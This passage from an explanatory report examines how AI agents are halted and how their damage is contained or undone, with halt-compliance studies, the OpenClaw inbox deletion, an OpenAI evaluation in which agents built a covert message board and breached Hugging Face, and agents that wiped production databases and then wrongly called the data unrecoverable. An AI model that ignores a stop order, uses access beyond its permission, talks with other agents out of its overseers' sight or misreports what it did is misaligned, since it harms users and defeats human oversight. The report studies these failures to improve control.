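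If her version had the six-word list, sending only "stop" from her phone would probably have ended the run. Few people would guess that the word must be sent alone, especially in an emergency, when most people add words to make an order more forceful. Strict matching lets a user ask the agent to stop a newsletter subscription without also halting the job. But an unnecessary halt usually does far less harm than a missed one, so an agent that can delete things should lean towards stopping.

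The longer list still requires an exact match. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, does not list "stop deleting my emails" or "wait", which was one of the original six entries. The page tells users to ask the agent to kill any background process it has started, and that request again depends on the model.

Keyboard stops can be ambiguous too. GitHub explains that the Esc key in its Copilot agent cancels the current operation only if no permission dialog is open and no prompts are waiting. If prompts are waiting, Esc clears them and the operation keeps running, so pressing it once may not stop the agent. The hard stop is Ctrl+C.

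### Queued, unread or disregarded

A setting determines how OpenClaw handles a message that isn't a stop phrase. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four modes for messages that arrive during a run.

| Mode | What happens to "Stop deleting my emails" |
|---|---|
| Steer | The model receives it after the running tool calls finish and before its next decision |
| Follow-up | The model receives it after the run has ended |
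| Collect | The software combines it with other waiting messages, and the model receives them after the run has ended |
| Interrupt | The software aborts the run and starts a new one with this message |

The default mode today is steer. An earlier default, collect, would have held all three of Yue's orders until the agent had finished deleting. In interrupt mode, even her question at 6:00 would have ended the run.

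Steering can also be slow because it lets a running tool finish. One of the agent's commands included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. If the loop ran inside that command, it could have deleted many emails before the model could read anything new.

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident entry with AI-generated text, states that the agent "ignored her commands". That wording suggests the model read her messages and carried on, which nobody has established. In her post, she said only that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

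Yue's queue setting would largely settle this. The agent appears to have started new commands after her first order. If the software was steering, the model should have received that order before choosing its next command, and continuing would mean that it disregarded her. If the software was collecting messages, her orders did not reach the model in time. The lack of any visible reply is consistent with collecting, but a model can also read an order without replying. OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session, and Yue's would show when each message reached the model. Without the transcript, or at least her version and settings, either explanation is possible.

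### What a stop message depends on

A stop enforced by the harness only has to reach the harness and match something it recognizes. With a stop message, the software must deliver the order between two steps, because a model takes in nothing new while a tool is running or while it is writing a reply. The model must then pick the order out from everything else in the session, which in Yue's case included long lists of emails, and interpret it correctly. "Do not do that" could mean "stop deleting" or "don't delete it that way", and a model that took the second meaning might try another command. Finally, the model must give the order priority over its task.

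A stop message has to be delivered, read, interpreted correctly and obeyed, and any of these steps can fail. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the message would stop the agent about 66% of the time. These rates are invented, and a real model might do much better or worse.

A stop message also takes longer to work, because the current tool call has to finish and the model then has to write its next reply.

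### Testing whether models obey a halt

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often models stop when told to. The agent had to check a server's health by reporting its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. Its only tool ran commands that could read from the server but not change it. After the agent's first or second command, the test software delivered a notice that the operation had been halted, with instructions for the agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

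In half the halted runs, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, as it might if the server had sent the request to stop. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

| Condition | Runs | Stopped | Mentioned the halt | Average further commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in command output | 20 | 0 | 0 | About 2.5 |
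| Halt in the conversation | 20 | 0 | 20 | About 2.5 |
| No halt | 20 | Not applicable | Not applicable | All 20 finished the task |

Where the notice appeared determined whether the models mentioned it but had no effect on whether they stopped. In the conversation runs, they typically finished the remaining commands, wrote the summary and only then noted that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology. The silence in Yue's chat is therefore weak evidence that the agent hadn't understood the order, since a model can understand an order and not respond to it until the work is done.

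Models have good reason to distrust instructions inside tool results, because attackers plant instructions there, like the hidden refund request in Khan's support ticket. A model that ignores a halt in command output may therefore be showing the caution that developers want. That reason doesn't apply to the 20 runs in which the halt arrived in the conversation.

The task was also short and harmless. With two or three read-only commands left, finishing could look like an orderly way to wind down, and Munirathinam acknowledges that the test can't distinguish that from ignoring the notice. But the notice said to issue no further commands, and in an inbox, two or three more commands could each trash a batch of emails.

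The result does not hold for every model. Munirathinam repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, placing the halt in the command output after the second command. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs and mentioned the halt in 19. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. With so few runs, Gemini's true stopping rate could be from 56% to 94%, but the gap between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

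A model's obedience in one situation is also a poor guide to its obedience in another. In a separate test, the server displayed a notice prohibiting automated access when the agent first connected. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and Gemini in only 11, although Gemini had complied more often in the halt test. A developer who checked only whether an agent respects such a notice could therefore pick the model that is worse at stopping.

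Munirathinam also cites earlier tests that found some models acting against being shut down.

### The same halt, enforced by the harness

Munirathinam then had the harness decide whether to stop, instead of the model. The harness searched every tool result for the first line of the halt notice, which has a fixed format, and ended the loop as soon as it found that line. The test covered six models and used simulated tools.

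When the harness enforced the halt, all 120 runs stopped with no further tool calls. In 60 runs without a halt, the harness never stopped by mistake. As Munirathinam says, the perfect score follows from the design, because the code always ends the loop when a particular line appears. The runs do show that the mechanism worked with six real models, including when they requested several tool calls at once.

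In the comparison runs, the same models received the same halt but could decide for themselves whether to stop. They stopped in 28 of 120 runs, or 23%. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100. Together, the six models made 195 tool calls after the halt.

Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the six, stopped in at most 5 of its 20 runs. This is some evidence that the problem persists in models released after 2024, but it comes from one model on a simulated task, with the halt placed in tool output. Comparable results for other 2026 models are hard to find, so anyone planning to rely on stop messages would have to test the model they use.

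Munirathinam's harness and OpenClaw's stop list both look for fixed text and act on it without consulting the model, so neither responds to a halt worded differently. Munirathinam's harness also lets anyone who can write to a tool result stop the agent. A malicious website could print that text and end a useful run, so a harness should accept such a halt only from sources the operator trusts.

### When the user changes the order

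People interrupt agents more often to correct them than to end the work. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. They rewrote each task so that the first request was wrong or incomplete and a later message fixed it. An *addition* supplied a missing detail, a *revision* corrected a mistake, and a *retraction* removed a requirement the user no longer wanted. In the main tests, the message arrived after 60% of the number of steps the agent had taken in a run with only the first request.

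The percentages below are the share of tasks in which the agent met the final request, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

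The models used the messages. Opus met the final request in 54% of the revision tasks when it received the correction, and in 2% when it didn't. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the interruption.

Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions remains difficult for strong models. Their figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the interruption, because the comparison runs received only the faulty first request and no run received the complete request at the start. An agent that fails 45% of tasks when the user adds to the request partway through might fail nearly as many with the complete request from the start, because the tasks are hard.

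The retractions provide a little evidence that the interruption itself does harm. In 5 to 10 tasks per model, the agent succeeded without the message but failed when it received it. Some of those differences may be random, since a model can act differently on a second attempt.

The researchers also varied when the message arrived. Opus did better with late messages, scoring 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came at four fifths. They report that weaker models did worse with late messages, but in the table behind this claim, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results on every website at three of the four times. That is almost certainly a copying error, so the claim needs checking.

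In one example, a user changes an order while the agent is working on it. The user asks how much longer it takes to walk to a university than to drive, and the agent enters the city centre as the starting point. The user then says that the trip starts at Randyland, an art museum. In the failed run, the agent reads the message but leaves the old starting point in the form, so it answers for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it replaces the starting point and has the site recalculate both routes before answering.

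The agent therefore has to find what it did under the old order and decide whether that work still holds. On a map site it can retype an address, but earlier work in an inbox may be much harder to correct. If Yue had written "keep anything from my family" at 6:01, an agent that obeyed from then on would still have left her family's earlier emails in the trash. To carry out the order fully, it would have had to search the trash and restore them, so an agent that had already deleted emails without permission would have been running more commands. Stopping it first would have let her decide whether to trust it with the repair.

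## Stopping one agent after others have used its output

An agent's mistake can keep doing harm after the agent has stopped, because other agents may already be acting on its output. Zhan and colleagues compared several ways to stop such mistakes from spreading, first in the smart-home service where a bad schedule led to wrong lamp commands.

### A wrong schedule in a smart home

Three agents run the service. A planner writes a schedule of device settings once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and operates a desk lamp. An automation agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. In the controlled runs, scripted programs replace the language models, so every response is tested on the same fault.

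The planner's schedule contains a wrong entry. The assistant keeps its memory between conversations, so the researchers count every answer and lamp command it gives after reading the schedule as contaminated. When the alert came late, 15 seconds after the assistant started serving users, 15 of the service's 81 tasks were already contaminated in a typical run, and 13 wrong lamp commands could still be prevented.

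The table shows what happened after the late alert, averaged over five runs of each response.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Contaminated answers | Automation commands carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links to other agents | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team, including the assistant | 0 | 0 | 10 |
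| Block every device | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Trace the schedule and pause all contaminated work | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Trace the schedule and withdraw only the lamp permission | 0 | 33 | 10 |

Blocking the planner's output made no difference, because the assistant already had the schedule in memory. Blocking every device protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent, which had done nothing wrong. Both responses based on tracing stopped the incorrect commands and left the automation agent running.

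Stopping the planner's team did as well as tracing and pausing. Zhan and colleagues object that it protected the lamp only by shutting down the assistant, but their own quarantine also shut the assistant down. Withdrawing only the lamp permission let the assistant keep answering, but none of its answers after the alert was correct. Someone relying on those answers would probably have been better off with none. The smart-home result is good evidence against stopping only the source or blocking every device, but it gives little reason to prefer tracing to stopping the team.

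Blocking the source worked best when the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. It prevented every wrong command, and all 45 answers were correct. The tracing responses also protected the lamp, but each held back the schedule in time in only one run out of five, so the assistant averaged 9 correct answers out of 45. An operator who catches a bad output early should block it immediately, then trace the agents that read it.

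### How the tracing works

In Airlock, a supervising program on each machine handles and logs every message, file and device command. Agents do not hold device passwords or pass data to each other directly. A central coordinator combines the logs into a graph of which task read which output.

When an alert names a faulty output, the coordinator works forward from it:

1. It marks every task that has read the faulty output.
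2. It marks what those tasks produced afterwards, then the tasks that read that, and so on.
3. It marks later conversations that share a memory with a marked one.
4. It finds the actions that marked tasks have requested or could still request.
5. It tells the supervising programs which tasks or actions to block.

A task that read a file before the file became faulty stays unmarked.

The coordinator has to consider future requests because most of the harmful actions have not reached a queue yet. When the late alert came, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions. Tasks that had not yet run were going to request the other 75, so cancelling everything in the queue would have missed them.

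The graph shows what a task received, but not whether the task relied on it. The software assumes that a task used all its inputs unless the task declares which ones it used. In a trial with three coding agents, three pieces of outdated text led the software to mark 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board. The software also marked an agent that had opened a faulty document to repair it. Tracing can therefore delay work that has nothing wrong with it, including the repair.

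Once the coordinator has marked the contaminated work, it can respond in two ways. *Full quarantine* pauses all the marked tasks and holds their output. The *optimized cut* gives each possible block a cost, which is an estimate of the healthy work it would interrupt, and then solves this problem:

*choose the blocks with the lowest total cost that leave no route from contaminated work to a protected action*

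The operator decides which actions to protect. In the smart home, the operator protected device commands but not answers, so the simplest solution was to withdraw the assistant's permission to use the lamp.

Agents keep working while the coordinator calculates, and a contaminated message may already be on its way to another machine. So if time is short, the coordinator starts with a wider set of temporary holds. It releases the ones it doesn't need only after every machine has confirmed its blocks and the coordinator has read each machine's log up to that machine's confirmation.

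Zhan and colleagues prove that after this point, which they call convergence, no contaminated protected action can take effect. The proof assumes that the alert identifies the true source and that every action passes through a supervising program. It does not cover actions between the alert and convergence, which were 0.18 seconds apart in the median run.

### Whether the blocks arrive in time

In the smart home, even a slow stop command left about five seconds to decide what to block. The coordinator needed about a tenth of a second, so it easily met the timing condition. An operator reading the logs to find out who had seen the schedule would probably take too long.

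The researchers also added delays of one and four seconds to the stop commands. With the four-second delay, a version of the software that ignored deadlines let a contaminated action through in 1 of 12 runs, because the block it relied on arrived after the action. The normal version let none through. A single failure is weak evidence that checking deadlines helps, although the reason for the failure is clear.

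A more serious limitation is that the researchers supplied most of the alerts and named the true source in them. In 36 other runs, the alert named only the first visible symptom, and the software started from that symptom. It prevented all further contaminated actions in the 27 runs on three of the workflows, but failed to do so in all nine runs on the fourth, where a wrong plan had also reached branches that the symptom did not affect. The true source was second on the software's list of suspects every time, so starting from the top two would have included it but paused more work.

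### Workflows where the error crosses teams

The case for tracing is stronger in workflows where an error spreads from one team of agents to another. Zhan and colleagues tested each response 54 times on workflows with seven agents. They counted a run as clean if no contaminated protected action took effect after the alert. They counted healthy work that was at risk as kept if it finished without the software repeating it.

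| Response | Clean runs, out of 54 | Median work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task planned to follow the faulty one | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected types of action | 54 | 65% |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Optimized cut | 54 | 100% |

Stopping the team had worked in the smart home, but it failed in most of these runs because agents outside the team had already read the bad output.

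The optimized cut did better than full quarantine in the table, but the difference was only 4.3 percentage points in 48 matched runs and could be due to chance. Quarantine needed fewer than half as many control messages as the cut, but it did worse when contaminated agents kept starting new tasks. In the most severe version of that test, quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the cut kept all of it.

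The researchers tested the same kinds of fault on two widely used systems. With Google's software for the A2A standard, cancelling the faulty agent gave a clean result in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every task worked in all 42 but saved none of the work that was at risk. In LangGraph, an operator can return a workflow to a saved state from before the fault and run it again. That prevented further contaminated actions in all 18 runs, but the software repeated 111 tasks and 25 actions in the outside world.

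Zhan and colleagues also tested real language models, which used a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby, and controlled physical lamps. Every model that read a corrupted booking acted on it. With either form of tracing, no wrong lamp command or room announcement took effect after the alert. When the planner had read the corrupted booking, quarantine left all six of the users' test questions unanswered, while the optimized cut let the assistant answer five of them correctly. Only one question concerned the affected room, so it was useful to keep this assistant running, which was not the case for the smart-home assistant.

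### The failure with 63 agents

Airlock stopped working when the researchers increased the number of agents to 63. They ran this larger workflow 22 times, dividing it among 16, 32 or 63 simulated sites on two computers. No run converged, and only one was clean after the alert.

The stop commands were fast and were typically confirmed in about 38 milliseconds. The delay came from the coordinator, which stored all the logs in a single database and could not keep up. With 63 sites, a log entry typically took 52 to 91 seconds to arrive, though an appendix gives 51 to 63 seconds for the same set-up. Either delay is far too long when an action is due in a few seconds. The coordinator was tracing the spread as it had been a minute earlier, and agents acted on contaminated data before the log entries showing that they had read it reached the coordinator.

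The researchers' simulator predicted that every matching run with 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten was. The simulator modeled log entries as arriving instantly. Most of the project's about 26,000 runs also came from this simulator, so those results are weak evidence about large systems.

The software detected its own failure and reported the outcome as indeterminate. It never reported the fault as contained, and it released no holds early. An operator who sees that report can still stop the whole workflow. Zhan and colleagues put the current limit at roughly ten agents on three machines. They suggest dividing the coordinator's work among several programs, a change they have not yet tested.

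### Stop decisions in the Hugging Face incident

Zhan and colleagues cite a much larger case as a reason for their work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators were from outside OpenAI but worked from data it supplied.

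In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the dates of its own decisions.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Investigated an alert and let the evaluation run | The whole evaluation |
| 5–6 July | Took the package service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service | The models, and any agents started later |
| 19 July | Began stopping the active evaluation runs | New runs, which OpenAI had fully blocked by 20 July |
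| 20 July | Blocked the evaluation from starting and cut the agents' network access | Other work with the same models |
| 23–25 July | Shut down work with the family of models behind most of the attack | One more version, which OpenAI found and shut down on 29 July |

The alert of 27 June concerned unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the right evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They already knew which run was responsible, so better tracing would not have changed the decision not to stop it.

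A stop that day might not have prevented the attack. The agents that carried it out came from evaluation runs that began on or after 7 July, so OpenAI would also have had to keep the evaluation stopped until it understood what had happened.

OpenAI acted on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the package service unavailable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. The leaders handling the response were repairing a damaged service, and nobody had asked them to keep the agents apart. They did not know about the board or understand its significance, although the responders of 27 June had identified it and another team had seen an agent using it in late May.

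Accounts differ on whether OpenAI stopped the experiments at this point. Zhan and colleagues write that halting the experiments did not end the activity. OpenAI writes only that cyber evaluations "resumed on July 7", which implies an interruption but not that anyone ordered it. The loss of the package service alone could have caused it. OpenAI's account is closer to the events, so a deliberate halt remains unproven.

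By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt service. OpenAI had removed the old messages and credentials, but the new agents ran on a model that had trained while an earlier board was in use. In a later review, OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for communicating through shared systems without permission, which probably helps explain why a new board appeared so quickly. Wiping a shared service does not change what a model has learned to do.

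OpenAI did not intervene during the attack of 11 to 13 July, because it did not know about it. Further groups of agents started on 10 and 11 July, and most of those that found the board joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that many runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July. Activity against Hugging Face then fell, partly because those runs had ended and partly because the agents weren't finding what they wanted. A pause on new runs would have kept the later groups out even if nobody had traced any messages.

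Hugging Face could not stop OpenAI's agents, but it could replace the credentials they had taken. It could do this without knowing whose agents were using them. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July about credentials found in the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response.

### Six hours on 19 July

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Nobody yet suspected a connection with Hugging Face, and responders first had to work out which evaluation was responsible. They began stopping it at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

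Some of the damage that day depended on work by agents from the previous week. Agents running a different model found material that the earlier ones had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. As with the smart-home assistant and its bad schedule, the output was still usable long after it was written, and stopping the earlier runs would not have removed it. On 20 July, responders also had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

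There is little reason to think Airlock could have contained this incident. It failed with 63 agents, and about 1,200 agents used the message board here. Its safety proof also assumes that agents do not attack the supervising programs or the logs, but these agents took control of parts of the infrastructure around them. Investigators could still apply its principle of finding out who has read an output, but they would need logs that the agents could not reach.

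OpenAI has since changed its rule for uncertain cases. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it, because their investigation had confirmed the alert.

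OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and a mechanism that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert. Both would shorten a delay like the one on 19 July, but the mechanism matters more at night or during a holiday, when the slowest step may be finding someone to decide.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so we should expect it to catch the same behaviour. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach.

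## A deleted production database, and what can be undone

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings. Jer Crane, the company's founder, said the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody could have noticed the mistake, decided what to do and stopped the agent in that time, so the harm depended on what people could undo afterwards.

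### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Crane published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours after the deletion. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions, and the agent deleted the production volume with a single request.

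The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted its backups. By Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy. The rental firms had no record of people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" even for customers who have set up none of their own. The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Railway says the customer has all its data back.

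Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said the data was restored within 30 minutes of their making contact. Crane's post quotes an earlier public reply from Cooper, so the 30 minutes must run from a later conversation. By then the data had been missing for more than 30 hours. Most of that time was spent finding out whether a copy existed and reaching someone who could use it.

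Railway's dashboard already delayed a volume deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel it. The agent used the programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the programming interface was permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. In another post, Abdelwahab explains that the software calculates a future deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion. The commit point is now two days after the request, so a person has time to notice it.

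Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab writes that customers could limit a token to a single project or environment, but that the screen for creating tokens didn't make that option obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion.

### Agents that were wrong about recovery

In its written apology to Crane, the agent called the deletion of a volume "irreversible". PocketOS couldn't undo the deletion by itself, but the data could be recovered from Railway's off-site copies, which the agent had no information about.

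In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service that writes and hosts software. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but Replit's agent deleted the live database. SaaStr counts 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles among the losses. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent's message to Lemkin: "I destroyed months of work in seconds." That message is the only evidence of how long the deletion took, and it is weak because the agent wrote of "months of work" when Lemkin had been building the app for nine days.

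The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. A user who trusted the agent's claim could have given up on recoverable data or started rebuilding it from nothing.

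In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes a third case, from February 2026, in which the customer's own screen was misleading. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure using a file that lists what exists. He had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform started building everything again. He cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates, so he told the agent to remove them.

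While it was doing so, Grigorev gave the agent an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current list with one that included the live system of DataTalks.Club, his course platform. The agent then ran Terraform's destroy command, which Grigorev allowed because he thought it would delete only the duplicates. The command deleted the whole platform, including two and a half years of students' work. The nightly snapshots disappeared from his console, but AWS staff found one on their side.

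| | Replit, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the deletion took | "Seconds", according to the agent | Not reported | 9 seconds, according to Crane |
| What the customer first learned about backups | The agent said none survived | The console showed no snapshots | The newest usable copy was three months old |
| What brought the data back | Replit's rollback feature | A snapshot that AWS staff found | Backups that Railway restored |
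| Time until recovery | Lemkin reported the loss and the recovery on the same date | 24 hours | More than 30 hours |

In all three cases, the first report was too pessimistic. These cases became public and may be unusually lucky, but they are a good reason to ask the hosting company before accepting an agent's word or an empty screen as proof that data is gone. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

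### Real actions, sagas and output commit

Database researchers worked on recovery long before AI agents existed. Their basic unit is the *transaction*, a group of actions that either all take effect or none do. In 1981 Jim Gray, a founder of the field, sorted actions by what a system must do about them when a transaction fails.

- The system can ignore an *unprotected* action, such as writing a temporary file.
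- The system can undo a *protected* action, such as changing a database record, and must do so.
- Nobody can undo a *real* action, such as dispensing cash.

Whether an action is protected (can be undone) or real (cannot be undone) depends on the service that carries it out. A volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but as far as any customer could tell, the same deletion through the API was permanent.

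Transactions suit short jobs, because the system may have to lock records until the job ends. A job lasting hours would keep everyone else waiting. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which splits a long job into short transactions. Each one takes effect immediately and comes with a compensating transaction that offsets it. If the third step fails, the system compensates for the first two in reverse order:

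*T₁, T₂, then C₂, C₁*

Suppose a rental firm's agent reserves a car, takes a deposit and then fails to book a driver. It compensates by refunding the deposit and canceling the reservation. But other people could see the reservation in the meantime, and the firm may have turned away a customer who wanted that car, a sale that compensation doesn't recover.

A compensating action can also go wrong. Grigorev's agent destroyed his platform while trying to remove what the cancelled command had created. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) makes a similar objection to SagaLLM, which applies sagas to agents. SagaLLM uses a language model to find the action that reverses each tool call, and the model may invent a wrong one. For common tools, a developer can write and test the reversal in advance.

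The *output commit problem* comes from research on computers that recover from crashes. A group of programs can save their states regularly and, after a crash, return together to the last saved point. A printer or a customer outside the group can't be returned to an earlier state with them. Before the system sends anything outside the group, it therefore has to save enough to guarantee that it will never need to return to a point before it sent the message.

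This protects against crashes but not mistakes. If an agent pays the wrong person, a perfect record of the payment will keep the agent from losing track of it but won't reverse it.

### Six actions and the harm that remains

| Agent's action | What recovery applies | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file under version control | Rollback to an earlier version | Anything that people or programs did with the faulty version |
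| Change to a database row | Rollback from a log or backup, while one survives | Decisions based on the wrong value, and later changes that the restore removes |
| Email moved to the trash | Rollback, until the mail service empties the trash | A message that someone missed in the meantime |
| Email sent | Compensation, through a correction | Whatever the recipient learned or did |
| Payment | Compensation, through a refund or a request to return the money | Fees, days without the money, or a recipient who refuses |
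| Secret disclosed | Neither | Everything a reader learned or copied |

The first three are protected actions in Gray's terms, but only while a good copy exists. OpenClaw's deletions from Summer Yue's inbox were in this group, which made them less serious than if the agent had replied to 200 people. A file edit is the easiest to reverse because version control keeps each saved version, but it can't restore an edit that nobody saved.

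A payment is easier to compensate for than a sent email. A $240 refund almost exactly cancels a $240 charge, but a correction can't make a customer forget an insulting message or another person's address, and some recipients will read only the first email.

An operator can replace a leaked password, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents took its credentials. Nobody can then use the old password, but anyone who has already copied data still has it. Some secrets, such as a medical diagnosis, can't be replaced, so only a check before disclosure helps.

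Even a complete rollback does not undo the harm done while the data was missing. PocketOS recovered its database, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their bookings.

### Why a saved state does not restore the world

An agent's saved state usually holds its conversation and its place in the task. Loading an earlier state makes the model continue from that point, but it doesn't change the payment service's records or the customer's inbox.

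If an agent issues a refund at 10:05 and an operator then restores the agent's state from 10:00, the agent no longer has a record of the refund and may issue it again. A LangGraph workflow can repeat a charge in the same way when it resumes after an approval.

Replit now says that returning to a checkpoint restores the app's files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the production database. A user who wants the code and the live data to match has to restore the production database separately, roll back to the same moment and publish the app again. Replit separated the two databases after Lemkin's loss. The separation protects live data from an agent working in development, but it also means that the rollback that recovered Lemkin's records would no longer recover them.

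Few research systems address this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. It recommends linking every outside effect to the stored records that justified it. If one of those records later proved false, an operator could list the payments and messages that needed compensation.

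### Rolling back while keeping the lessons

If rollback also erases the agent's memory of what went wrong, the agent may make the same mistake again. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, designed a system that restores the environment to an earlier point but preserves lessons from the failed attempt. It makes three decisions:

1. *When to go back.* The agent can ask for a rollback, and the software also schedules reviews, more often when progress looks doubtful. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, decides whether to continue.
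2. *Where to go back to.* The model first finds the stretch of work that probably caused the failure. Within that stretch it picks the latest saved point at which the obstacle is absent, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.
3. *What to keep.* The memory retains the goal, facts about the environment, routes that earlier attempts discovered, and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation.

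Leaving that out prevents confusion. If the agent took a key from a drawer before the rollback, the key is now back in the drawer. It is still useful for the agent to know that the drawer contains a key, but the statement "I have the key" is now false.

The researchers tested the system on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. The table gives the average success rate across all three. Reflexion adds written feedback, and GA-Rollback is an earlier rollback system.

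| Model | No recovery method | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | Yu and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

The new system had the best average with every model. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback did 15 percentage points worse than an agent with no recovery method. It rolled back about three times per task on the science experiments, compared with about once for the new system. An agent with a limited number of steps can waste many of them by repeatedly returning to an earlier point.

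Yu and colleagues also tested the parts separately on the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3. The full system succeeded in 76.8% of tasks, compared with 70.5% when it kept lessons without rolling back and 69.4% when it rolled back without keeping lessons. They conclude that the two parts complement each other, which is plausible, but the percentages fit a test of 271 tasks, so the differences would be only 17 and 20 tasks. Changing the reviews to a fixed schedule lowered the score to 69.0%, about as much as removing either part, so the timing of a rollback may matter as much as the ability to do one.

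Two of the test environments are simulations that software can reset completely, and for the tool questions the researchers restored the agent's files. None of the tests involve customers or banks. After a rollback, the system treats the results of undone actions as history that the agent must verify again. But a rollback can't unsend an email, so an agent with an email account would also need a reliable record of what it sent before deciding whether to write to the customer again.

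### Holding irreversible actions until the end

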